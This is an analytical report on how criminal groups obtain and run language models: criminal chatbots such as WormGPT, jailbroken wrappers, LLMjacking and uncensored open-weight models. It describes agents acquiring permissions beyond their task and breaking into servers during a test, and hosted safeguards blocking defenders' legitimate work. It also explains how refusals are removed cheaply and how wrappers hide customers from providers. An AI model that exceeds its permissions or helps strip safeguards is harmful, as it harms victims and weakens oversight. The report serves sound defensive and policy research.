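# How criminal groups operate language models, and what that implies for a stolen frontier model

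## What running a model safely would mean for a criminal group

A large language model is a program that writes text, including working code, in response to written requests. Criminals use the same models that other people use to draft letters and fix software. According to the security firm ReliaQuest, in 2024 they mostly used models to polish phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and write simple scripts, but AI has since become more central to the intrusions themselves (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*).

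A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through an account or a key, which works much like a password. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run or alter it. Most frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are hosted.

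Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, though inputs called jailbreaks can get a model to comply anyway. Providers that host models add their own safeguards. For Gemini, Google lists classifiers (programs that screen for suspect use), protections inside the model and the closing of malicious accounts. A thief who copied the weights would not get the account controls or the outside screening, and would have to build any replacements. The copied model would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that.

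That matters more once a model can act. An agent is a model that has tools, such as the ability to run commands on a computer, and works through many steps towards a goal. Its harness is the software that supplies the tools, a memory and a plan, and its operator is the person who sets the goals and reads the results. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal example that Google's investigators found. The attacker, who was probably after money, built a harness from a coding chatbot, a set of instructions and prepared playbooks. The agents took thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours and handled technical problems without an operator.

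Agents can also do more than they were asked to do. In CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), Courtney Guss of the security firm Semperis warns that agents tend to pursue a task by any means available, which can include acquiring permissions nobody meant them to have. She was addressing companies, but a criminal group running agents could face the same risk.

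Many of the best-documented criminal groups deal in ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Most now also steal data and demand money to keep it private. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers provide the software to outside attackers, called affiliates, for a share of the ransom. The developers may never meet the affiliates, who choose the victims, so they can enforce their rules only to the extent that they control the affiliates.

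### Four routes to a model

The simplest purchase is a subscription to a chatbot marketed to criminals, such as WormGPT. Some of these chatbots are wrapper services, whose sellers present the product as their own model but pass requests to someone else's. A group with more patience can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It may pick an uncensored model, which has been altered so that it seldom refuses, often by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Others steal access through LLMjacking, the use of someone else's model account or model server without permission, which saves money and makes the activity look like the account holder's. A criminal can also sign up for an ordinary commercial coding agent and misuse it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Anthropic's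 Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the research arm of a large security firm, lists the abuse of commercial models as the most common route, through either the criminal's own account or a stolen one. More criminals want to host their own models than actually do, because those who try complain of weaker models, more mistakes and expensive hardware. The trade in purpose-built criminal chatbots peaked and then declined as buyers lost faith in their quality. Members of The Gentlemen, a ransomware-as-a-service group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026, talked about running a local model on stolen data and admitted that they did not know how.

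So most criminals who want a capable model use a commercial service and accept that its provider can watch their work and cut them off. With a stolen frontier model, a group would have the same capability, and nobody outside the group could do either.

### Five practices, three purposes

Running such a model safely would take what can be called safety discipline. It consists of five practices, none of them peculiar to AI:

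- Testing before use. A garage drives a car round the block after replacing the brakes, before the owner gets it back.
- Limits on what a system may touch. A hotel cleaner's key card opens the bedrooms but not the office.
- Human approval of consequential steps. A bank clerk rings the customer before sending an unusually large transfer.
- Monitoring, with the means to stop. A worker watches the conveyor belt with a red button in reach. A camera with no button would not count.
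- Learning from failures. A restaurant that made its guests ill traces the cause to a fridge and changes how the cooks check it.

Companies already get similar advice. One commentator in Financier Worldwide's *Ransomware continues to pose biggest cyber threat* tells them to treat AI agents as untrusted identities, give them the least access the task allows, monitor them continuously and isolate them from sensitive systems.

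A criminal group could do all of this and still be dangerous to everyone else, because the practices can serve different ends. Operational security protects the group from identification, infiltration and arrest, quality control makes the product work, and restraint spares outsiders from harm.

A criminal group may test its software for operational security, quality control or restraint. A ransomware developer who checks that the program carries no trace of its author is practicing operational security. Checking that the decryption key restores the files is quality control, since a victim who expects a useless key has less reason to pay. Checking that the program stays within the intended victim's network, and does not spread to a hospital, would be restraint. Knowing only that a group tests its software is not enough to tell which of these checks it runs.

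A criminal group will probably take care over operational security and whether its product works, but less care to prevent harm to outsiders, because that harm doesn't fall on its members. A lapse in operational security can put them in prison, and a faulty product loses them the ransom. In extortion, harming outsiders can even raise the price, and attackers do it deliberately for that purpose. Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026) reports a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals, all from organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37% of those organisations, and 23% had experienced swatting, a false emergency call that sends police to someone's home.

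What criminals say about AI fits the same pattern. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied conversations on cybercrime forums and found doubts about whether AI works and how it might affect criminal business models and operational security. The administrator of The Gentlemen, who built a management tool in three days with AI's help, cautioned colleagues about quality, telling them that "you still need to understand what you are doing."

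Self-interest can produce restraint too. A group that paralyses a hospital may attract more police attention than the ransom is worth. But this restraint should last only as long as the danger to the group, and it should be weakest where nobody can check. For example, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl write in *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, that Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024 and showed that it had never deleted stolen data, even for victims who paid.

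Criminal groups are not necessarily good at operational security or quality control. Lyne and MacColl compare many of them to "badly run tech startups" that stick with whatever works. When the Cl0p group got into more than a thousand victims' data through a single software flaw, there were signs that it struggled to handle the volume. Such groups have an incentive to be competent, but they lack a similar incentive to avoid harming strangers.

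### Where the evidence comes from

Criminal groups don't publish safety audits, so outsiders have to infer how they run their models from sources that each cover only some groups.

Providers' misuse reports give the most direct evidence of how criminals use models, because a provider can read what the operator asked for. But a provider sees only the use of its own models, so it loses track of a criminal who moves to an open-weight model on private hardware. It also decides which cases to publish. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence than most providers have: misuse of Gemini, the group's own research, and break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated for clients.

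Investigators sometimes find a server that criminals left open, with logs, instructions and even the consoles from which they ran their agents. No other source shows so much of their daily practice, but it is also the most misleading one for judging their safety discipline. People who forget to lock their own server probably skip other precautions too, while a careful group would leave nothing to find. This selection problem is large. Check Point Research reports that in most of the AI-driven intrusions it documented over the past year, the attacker's own mistakes or the provider's monitoring revealed the AI's role, rather than anything the victim had in place.

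Leaked internal chats show members of criminal groups talking to each other rather than to customers or the public. The best known are from the ransomware group Conti. Leaked chats from another group, Black Basta, show members using ChatGPT for phishing, fixing code and checking stolen email addresses, which RUSI's commentators compare to a software developer's everyday chores. Leaks overrepresent groups that are large enough to need an internal chat and fail to keep it secure. They also miss anything members were careful to discuss elsewhere.

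Researchers set up decoy servers that look vulnerable and record what visitors do. These records are direct evidence of attackers' behaviour, but they overrepresent attackers who choose targets indiscriminately. They also cover only activity on the decoy, so they show little about how an operator treats a real victim.

Forum posts are plentiful and easy to collect, but they record what people say, which may differ from what they do. Dupont and colleagues began with 12,707 discussion threads from the first seven months of 2025 and kept 163 conversations, with 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Sellers on such forums advertise and beginners speculate, while an established crew has little reason to explain its methods to strangers. Check Point found that discussion of self-hosted models grew steadily while most operators went back to commercial tools.

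Sources disagree about how much skill criminals need to use AI, probably partly because they rely on different evidence. Check Point, working largely from striking incidents, finds that criminals need less expertise than before. Researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde searched a database of over 100 million underground posts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Their paper, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), concludes that criminals have widely taken up AI coding since the start of 2026, but that only those who were already skilled use it effectively. Both could be right, since incident reports cover exceptional operators, while forums show what ordinary ones do.

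Much of this evidence comes from security firms, which sell protection against the threat they measure. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) is the worst case so far. It attributed some 80% of ransomware attacks to criminals who used AI, and two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. MIT's business school withdrew the paper after practitioners ridiculed its lack of evidence (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*). A vendor's finding deserves more weight when it weakens the case for buying the vendor's products. Securin (2026), which also sells security products, looked at 7,061 confirmed ransomware victims of 117 groups and found only a small number of campaigns in which AI was critical to the attack.

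### What victims can know

Totals in surveys of victims can also be hard to interpret. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) reports that criminals used their own AI in 40% of attacks and exploited the victim's AI systems in 44%. Adding these shares to get 84% is right only if no attack involved both. That seems odd, since attackers who use AI would presumably also exploit the victim's. Perhaps respondents had to choose one answer. If they could choose both, and Semperis simply added the shares, the true total is lower.

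The 44% is the more believable part. A company can check its own systems' records for signs of misuse, though it may misread them, but it cannot inspect the attacker's computer. Check Point Research writes that AI's part in building malware is "often invisible in the finished artifact". The firm learned this from VoidLink, an attack framework of 88,000 lines that one developer built with AI in under a week. Its researchers first thought a coordinated team had written VoidLink. They discovered their mistake through a lapse in the developer's operational security, not by analysing the malware, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026). An IT manager busy restoring a network is unlikely to recognise AI's role when specialists examining the malware could not.

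The French answers support the same conclusion. Respondents in France reported that attackers used AI in only 1% of attacks, compared with 40% across the nine countries. Ransomware groups work across borders, and it is hard to see why they would use AI so much less in France. More likely, respondents differed in how they understood the question or how readily they guessed.

A victim may credit AI with a well-written email that a person wrote, or miss an agent that carried out most of the attack, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 84%. The survey also cannot show whether AI helps attacks succeed, because Semperis questioned only organisations where an attack had succeeded. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said that AI made the attack more effective, but they could not know this without seeing the same attack carried out without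 AI.

"In some way" covers everything from a translated phishing message to an agent operating freely in a network. Even if the 84% figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether anyone tested, limited or monitored the agent. The same respondents are much more reliable on threats to staff. 57% reported threatening texts, letters or packages, which recipients see directly and don't have to infer.

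## WormGPT, FraudGPT and their successors

Criminal chatbots are easier to study than most criminal uses of AI because their sellers advertise them. But an advertisement is weak evidence that a product works, or even that it exists, and there is little other evidence for some of the best-known chatbots.

### The two famous names

WormGPT appeared on Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum, in the summer of 2023. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, on malware-related data. GPT-J-6B has about six billion weights, which was small even by 2023 standards. A subscription to WormGPT cost €109 a month.

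That August one of the makers, a recent IT graduate from a Portuguese polytechnic, told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had done only about a third of the work himself, that roughly 200 customers had paid, and that the model had become "5 or 6 times better" since its release (Krebs on Security, 2023). WormGPT closed the same month. Its makers blamed the publicity, and Information Security Buzz, a trade site, links the closure to Krebs's revealing the identity of one of them.

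Security researchers who tried WormGPT in 2023 got it to write fluent phishing emails, so a working model of some kind existed. The claims about its training data, number of customers and improvement come only from its makers.

In *Malla*, an Indiana University study, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and counted 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They put the revenue at $28,325, which looks too high. That figure values 0.24 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per coin, but bitcoin traded below $32,000 that summer. At the prices of the time, the coins in both addresses were worth roughly $11,000, close to what 84 one-month subscriptions would have brought in.

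The last payment arrived in September, after the closure, and the shop was still online in June 2024. Lin and colleagues paid for access but never received it, and other forum users reported the same.

FraudGPT went on sale in July 2023 for €90 a month, and its sellers promised malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. The Indiana researchers paid for it too, again got nothing, and never learned which model it used, if any. Forum users were calling it a scam. Another seller later advertised a chatbot called Machiavelli GPT as an upgraded FraudGPT, so the name still had some value.

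### What 212 services ran on

The Indiana study describes the market of 2023, and the models it covers are long out of date. It still merits a detailed look because its researchers bought the products and examined how they worked.

The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 that advertised criminal chatbots, covering 14 services. The other 198 of the 212 in the total were public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model. The researchers counted a chatbot if its description suggested malicious intent and it produced usable malicious output at least once in three attempts.

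The researchers asked the seller of each of the 14 services for a free trial copy and paid only if the seller refused. They obtained nine samples, two free and seven bought. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money and delivered nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked what it could do, and turned them away. So the most famous products and the most expensive one, BLACKHATGPT at $199 a month, are missing from all of the study's tests.

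The researchers used several methods to find out which model a service ran on. Source code identified the model behind Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, as did the hosting page for XXXGPT and the network traffic for BadGPT. The evidence for three other services was less direct, so the researchers sent the same malicious requests to six candidate models, collected 15,114 responses and trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell the models apart by their answers. In testing, its precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that about 87% of its attributions to a model were right and it caught about 87% of each model's responses. The classifier could only choose among the six candidates, but its results agreed with other evidence, such as what the sellers said on their own pages.

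| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code requests that gave code able to compile | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | Dead, model retired |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 22% | Dead, website gone |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% | Working |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 67% | Dead, website gone |
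| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | Dead, model retired |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Altered version of Meta's Llama 2 | 21% | Working |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% | Dead, model retired |

Six of these seven were wrappers for OpenAI's models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored open-weight model. The remaining two samples, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts and cost ten forum tokens each. Most of the public chatbots also ran on OpenAI's models (180 of 198), while 16 ran on Anthropic's.

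### How well the output worked

The more expensive services were not reliably better. BadGPT cost twelve times as much as Evil-GPT and produced usable code less than half as often. Code can compile, meaning that a computer can run it, and still do nothing useful. The researchers asked the nine services for programs that would exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system, and tested them on a copy of the system. Of the 50 programs they got, 22 compiled and none worked. More than a third of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw.

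Simpler requests produced better results. Two security professionals reviewed 30 samples of code that had compiled and passed a virus scan, and judged 26 malicious.

The phishing results are more surprising, because these products were supposed to be good at fluent writing. The researchers showed 83 people a mix of genuine emails, phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5, and phishing emails from the criminal chatbots. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, but only 69% of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The chatbots tended to write urgent demands for account details, which people have learned to distrust. Participants also called more than a third of the genuine emails phishing, but this general suspicion should have affected both kinds of phishing email.

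Lin and colleagues also compared their samples of the chatbots' output with 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and found no close match. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because the email collection was tiny and a model seldom generates the same message twice.

### WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT and Xanthorox

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. Information Security Buzz reports that later variants ran on Grok, a commercial model from xAI, and on Mixtral, an open-weight model. In September 2025, another seller began advertising what Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4, for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access with the source code. The lifetime price is a little more than four monthly payments, perhaps because the underlying model costs almost nothing to run or because the seller doesn't expect to be around for long.

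Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a script to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer. The script worked, though Unit 42 describes it as rudimentary. WormGPT 4 also produced a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline. The sellers will not say whether they trained a model or only jailbroke someone else's.

KawaiiGPT is free, and Unit 42 had it running in under five minutes. It wrote a phishing email and simple scripts for moving between computers and stealing email files. Its creator presents it as a custom-built model and reports more than 500 registered users, but Unit 42 confirmed neither claim. In one update, the creator discussed developments involving "Grok / Claude", which suggests that at least some requests go to commercial models.

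These tests show that the tools will help with crimes and can produce working code, but not how often, because Unit 42 published a handful of successful examples and no failure rate. Its parent company also sells protection against AI threats. The Indiana researchers put each request to each service three times and counted the failures, and they found that the products differed in how often they failed.

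Xanthorox is the clearest case of a false label. Its sellers described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that would write malware and phishing material by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it was a set of open-source tools connected to several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini, and not a custom model. Google then disabled the accounts and projects behind it.

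### What sellers test and what they promise

Sellers of criminal chatbots already run models for other criminals on a small scale. A group with a stolen frontier model might do the same on a larger scale, so it is worth knowing whether these sellers test their products.

Sellers do prepare demonstrations. The Indiana researchers copied 45 malicious requests from screenshots in advertisements, 35 of them for code. Sellers also claimed abilities they never demonstrated, such as collecting bank card details. Apart from the demonstrations, there is little sign of quality control. BadGPT was advertised as able to create phishing websites, but it returned nothing usable for four out of five such requests. Anyone who had tested it on that task would have noticed. These records also contain no example of a seller checking what the output might do to people other than the customer's intended victim.

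Sellers advertised privacy from the start. WormGPT's listing called it "privacy focused". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* cites an advertisement from early 2023 that promised customers could break the law without anyone tracing them. Buyers cannot check such a promise, because the seller can keep whatever passes through its machines. Xanthorox's customers paid for a private system, but some of their requests went to Google.

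At least one seller limited use. WormGPT's makers had restricted what customers could do with it by the time of the Krebs on Security interview. They did so while the press was writing about them and one of them was about to be publicly named, so fear of the police explains the restrictions at least as well as concern for victims does. DarkBERT's seller also turned a customer away, but only for operational security, because the customer had asked too many questions.

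### How buyers judge quality

Buyers judge these services by screenshots, an occasional free trial and each other's opinions, which vary a good deal depending on where they are posted. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on the sellers' own listing pages, where several services had a series of good reviews. On other discussion pages, users reported scams involving WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but five of the nine services the researchers had obtained no longer worked.

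ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a reviewer who paid for WormGPT to avoid refusals and complained that it was "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and equally restrictive.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* contains many excited posts about chatbots that would talk about crime, but few about anything built with them. This may be because a beginner can see at once whether a chatbot refuses, but needs some skill to judge its code. Posters who tried to build something complained that the chatbots produced no usable code without expert guidance.

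In a farewell post that the researchers reproduce in altered wording, people claiming to be a chatbot's developers described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. But they also said it was built on GPT-J-6B, which is a different model. The researchers withhold the product's name. It sounds like WormGPT, but a later service, NanoGPT, claimed the same base model.

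### How much criminals use them

Criminals probably made little use of WormGPT and similar chatbots, at least on the open forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* draws on nearly 98,000 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that touched on AI. No more than 25 threads were discussing WormGPT at any one time. Developers advertised new crime chatbots on most of the major forums until late 2024, but talk about them had been declining since the beginning of that year, as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. Many posts were requests for free access. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used these tools successfully to learn hacking or to build something that worked. They think the long threads about criminal AI are mostly a social activity, like buying hacking gadgets and never using them.

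Other counts are similarly low. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned uncensored models, of which 20 promoted products such as WormGPT and NanoGPT. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, counted 109 mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar products, compared with 968 of general-purpose models. It also sorted posts by stage of the fraud. Most discussion of AI concerned tools and skills. In the stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money, AI came up 8 times in more than 1,000 posts and other events.

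*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* accepts that open forums miss groups that keep their methods to themselves. But it argues that when a criminal technique works, people start selling guides, add-ons and support for it, and it found no such trade around AI for the technical side of hacking. This argument seems right for a mass-market product like WormGPT, which needs publicity to attract customers, but it is much less convincing for a tool that a group builds for itself.

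Demand for AI has moved to ordinary commercial products, and so has the fraud. In the first half of 2026 the same researchers saw more scams on the forums, generally by sellers who took money for access to Anthropic's Claude that they didn't have.

### Living on someone else's model

The seller of a wrapper service controls the website, the price and the jailbreak, but the company that runs the model controls nearly everything else, including what the model refuses to do. When Lin and colleagues asked public chatbots that people had set up for abuse to produce phishing websites, about half of the answers were refusals on ethical grounds (48% on FlowGPT and 55% on Poe). Getting round refusals has since become harder. Forum members have complained since late 2024 that a jailbreak usually lasts a few days or a week, so a seller has to keep finding new ones to keep the product working.

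The provider can also end a service unintentionally. When OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working, though nothing suggests that OpenAI was targeting the three sellers. A deliberate ban, like Google's action against Xanthorox, can cut off all of a seller's customers at once, but a seller with other accounts, including stolen ones, can try to start again.

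But these controls only work when somebody uses them. A demonstration copy of XXXGPT was on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, against the site's rules. The Indiana researchers reported the public chatbots to both platforms in the autumn of 2023, but 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available the following March. The provider also sees less through a wrapper than with a direct customer. All the requests arrive through the seller's accounts, so the provider may know what was asked without knowing which of the seller's customers asked it.

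Some forum members have reacted by moving to open-weight models on their own machines, despite the cost and the weaker results. No company can update those copies, so a jailbreak that works on one keeps working.

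## Uncensored open-weight models

A criminal who switches from jailbreaks to an open-weight model doesn't have to remove its refusals, because other people have already altered thousands of models and shared them for free. In 2024, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed about 600 under the name of one popular alteration method. By May 2026 it listed over 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A later count in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* was above 8,000. These totals probably include many copies of the same model in different formats.

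Uncensored models still refuse some requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested 84 uncensored models with 55 harmful requests each. The models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for ordinary models. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%. The paper counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the answers may have been useless.

The study's list of 11,598 uncensored models also includes some unaltered models whose developers never trained them to refuse. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads, the most of any model on the list. Download totals are therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

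### Who makes them

The makers of uncensored models seem to be mostly hobbyists, with some security researchers and a few companies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, found 3,471 original models from at least 1,055 makers between January 2024 and March 2026. Most makers (61%) had published only one. A largely separate group compresses these models so they run on home computers, and three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. One of the three belongs to a student in Cyprus, who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. 10a Labs did not try to identify anyone beyond their public profiles, so some makers could be criminals.

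Makers' descriptions of uncensored models suggest that few are meant for hacking. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 3,446 models labelled for erotic role-play and 413, less than 4% of the total, labelled for offensive cybersecurity. Security testers who break into systems with the owner's permission can use the cybersecurity models lawfully. Other users are tired of models that refuse innocent questions.

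The same model can serve lawful and criminal users. WhiteRabbitNeo, a model marketed to security teams for attack and defence, is also popular with cybercriminals, according to Cisco's security research group, Talos.

Removing a model from Hugging Face does little once others have copied it. Hugging Face took down one of the three large accounts after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies of the account's models remained elsewhere. Makers also went from publishing about 89 original uncensored models a month to about 338 after a free tool automated the uncensoring process in late 2025.

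### What is missing on a private machine

The provider of a hosted model can check accounts, keep logs, run classifiers and ban users. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the model's developer can also update, restrict or withdraw it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 model on the US government's orders, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*. No government could have cut off access to a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers.

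Anyone running a private model could add some of these controls using ready-made classifiers, but they don't have to. The trained refusals come with the weights, but RUSI cites researchers who removed them from a small Meta model in about five minutes for less than a dollar.

Some recent models hardly need altering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and refusals rarely hindered the work. One of the models, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A count of altered models therefore misses some that would help a criminal just as readily.

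Customers can also pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. The company can close a customer's account, but it might not screen the customer's requests. RUSI read the published documentation of five such companies and found no mandatory classifier covering every request and answer. A company might screen requests without saying so, but a criminal can shop around for one that doesn't screen them.

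### The case for open weights

Honest users also benefit from running a model without a provider that can block their requests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's hosted Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it is not a neutral source, but the problem is real. Defenders often have to make the same requests as attackers, and a classifier may be unable to tell them apart.

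This example supports publishing weights more than it supports removing refusals, since CBS News doesn't say that the models Hugging Face used were uncensored.

AISI lists other benefits of open weights. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. But AISI notes that release is permanent, so a developer who later discovers a dangerous ability cannot take the copies back.

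In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that they help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

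### How much criminals use them

According to Cisco Talos, uncensored models are plentiful. Several are available through popular free software for running models at home, and a seller advertised another, OnionGPT, on the dark-web forum Dread. But larger models, which generally give better results, need more powerful computers. Talos thinks this is one reason many criminals jailbreak legitimate models instead.

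According to RUSI's September 2026 analysis, most documented criminal activity has so far involved closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. But two of its three main examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can see only their own customers' activity. Downloaded models don't even need an internet connection (WYSU, 2026).

Evidence that doesn't come from model providers supports the same conclusion, though. Check Point found that most operators were returning to commercial tools, and the forum studies found little successful use of anything marketed as uncensored. Some users are interested in self-hosting. Of the 32 underground listings in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 12 that weren't selling a product contained advice from experienced users on building a private alternative to WormGPT.

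Two studies of public code differ on how many applications involving uncensored models are malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 229 and classified only 14 as malicious, about 6%, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling and none for hacking. The lower share seems more trustworthy because two security professionals read the code and descriptions for that study, whereas 10a Labs relied on a language model's labels without having people check them. 10a Labs also defined malicious broadly enough to include content that merely exploits the lack of safeguards. Its later and larger sample did include nine dedicated malware generators, but their publication doesn't show that anyone used them to attack a victim.

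*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, is the closest thing to a census of self-hosted models. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 computers running models with Ollama, a free program, that anyone on the internet could reach. The most common models were small to mid-size, with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights. At least 201 of the computers, about one in 870, had standard "uncensored" instructions for the model to drop its safeguards.

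SentinelLABS calls the count of 201 a lower bound because it could read the instructions on only some of the computers. The method would also miss a model with altered weights and ordinary instructions. However, the count may include models that still follow their safeguards despite being told to ignore them.

The figure of 201 isn't a count of criminals, because a hobbyist might use the same instructions and a careful criminal wouldn't leave the server open. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, an executive at SentinelOne, the parent company of SentinelLABS, described the use of such machines as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal", but that description doesn't include the proportions.

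Criminals almost certainly run some uncensored models, since these models are free and easy to find, but nothing here shows that they are important to serious criminal groups.

### How far behind the frontier they are

Criminals have had one reason to avoid hosting their own models in the weak results those models produced. In the 2023 market that Lin and colleagues studied, two hosted OpenAI models wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two uncensored open-weight models they tested. The best open-weight models have since become much more capable.

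In July 2026 AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and on simulated company networks where a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released just under seven months earlier.

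V4-Pro did worse in that simulation than the headline suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even at release. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. The simulations also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

AISI warns against generalizing its results, which cover only cyber capabilities, to other abilities. The estimate also may not hold for later models. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI doesn't know whether open-weight developers will match them as quickly.

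The open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But the hardware to run the largest open-weight models privately can cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. Most uncensored models are far smaller, most commonly 3 to 8 billion weights, so AISI's estimate doesn't describe what a typical hobbyist or petty criminal has at home.

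The estimate affects how much a stolen frontier model would be worth to a well-funded group. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, the group's hacking advantage over people using free models would last months rather than years, unless the group stole a newer model.

### Whether anyone tests the altered model

None of these studies records anyone testing a model for reliability or side effects after altering it for crime. A group could run such tests without leaving a trace, but there is no public evidence that any has.

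Makers sometimes measure whether the alteration worked. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, reported a refusal rate of 2.2% for an uncensored model it had commissioned. A refusal rate doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, and a model that complies more often doesn't always give better answers. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion, although larger models generally give better answers.

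A criminal group has selfish reasons to check more than this. Cisco Talos warns that a downloaded model file can contain hidden malicious code, and says researchers have found such files on Hugging Face. A group that runs a stranger's model without inspecting it could give someone else access to its computers. An altered model that gives wrong answers more often would also waste the group's time.

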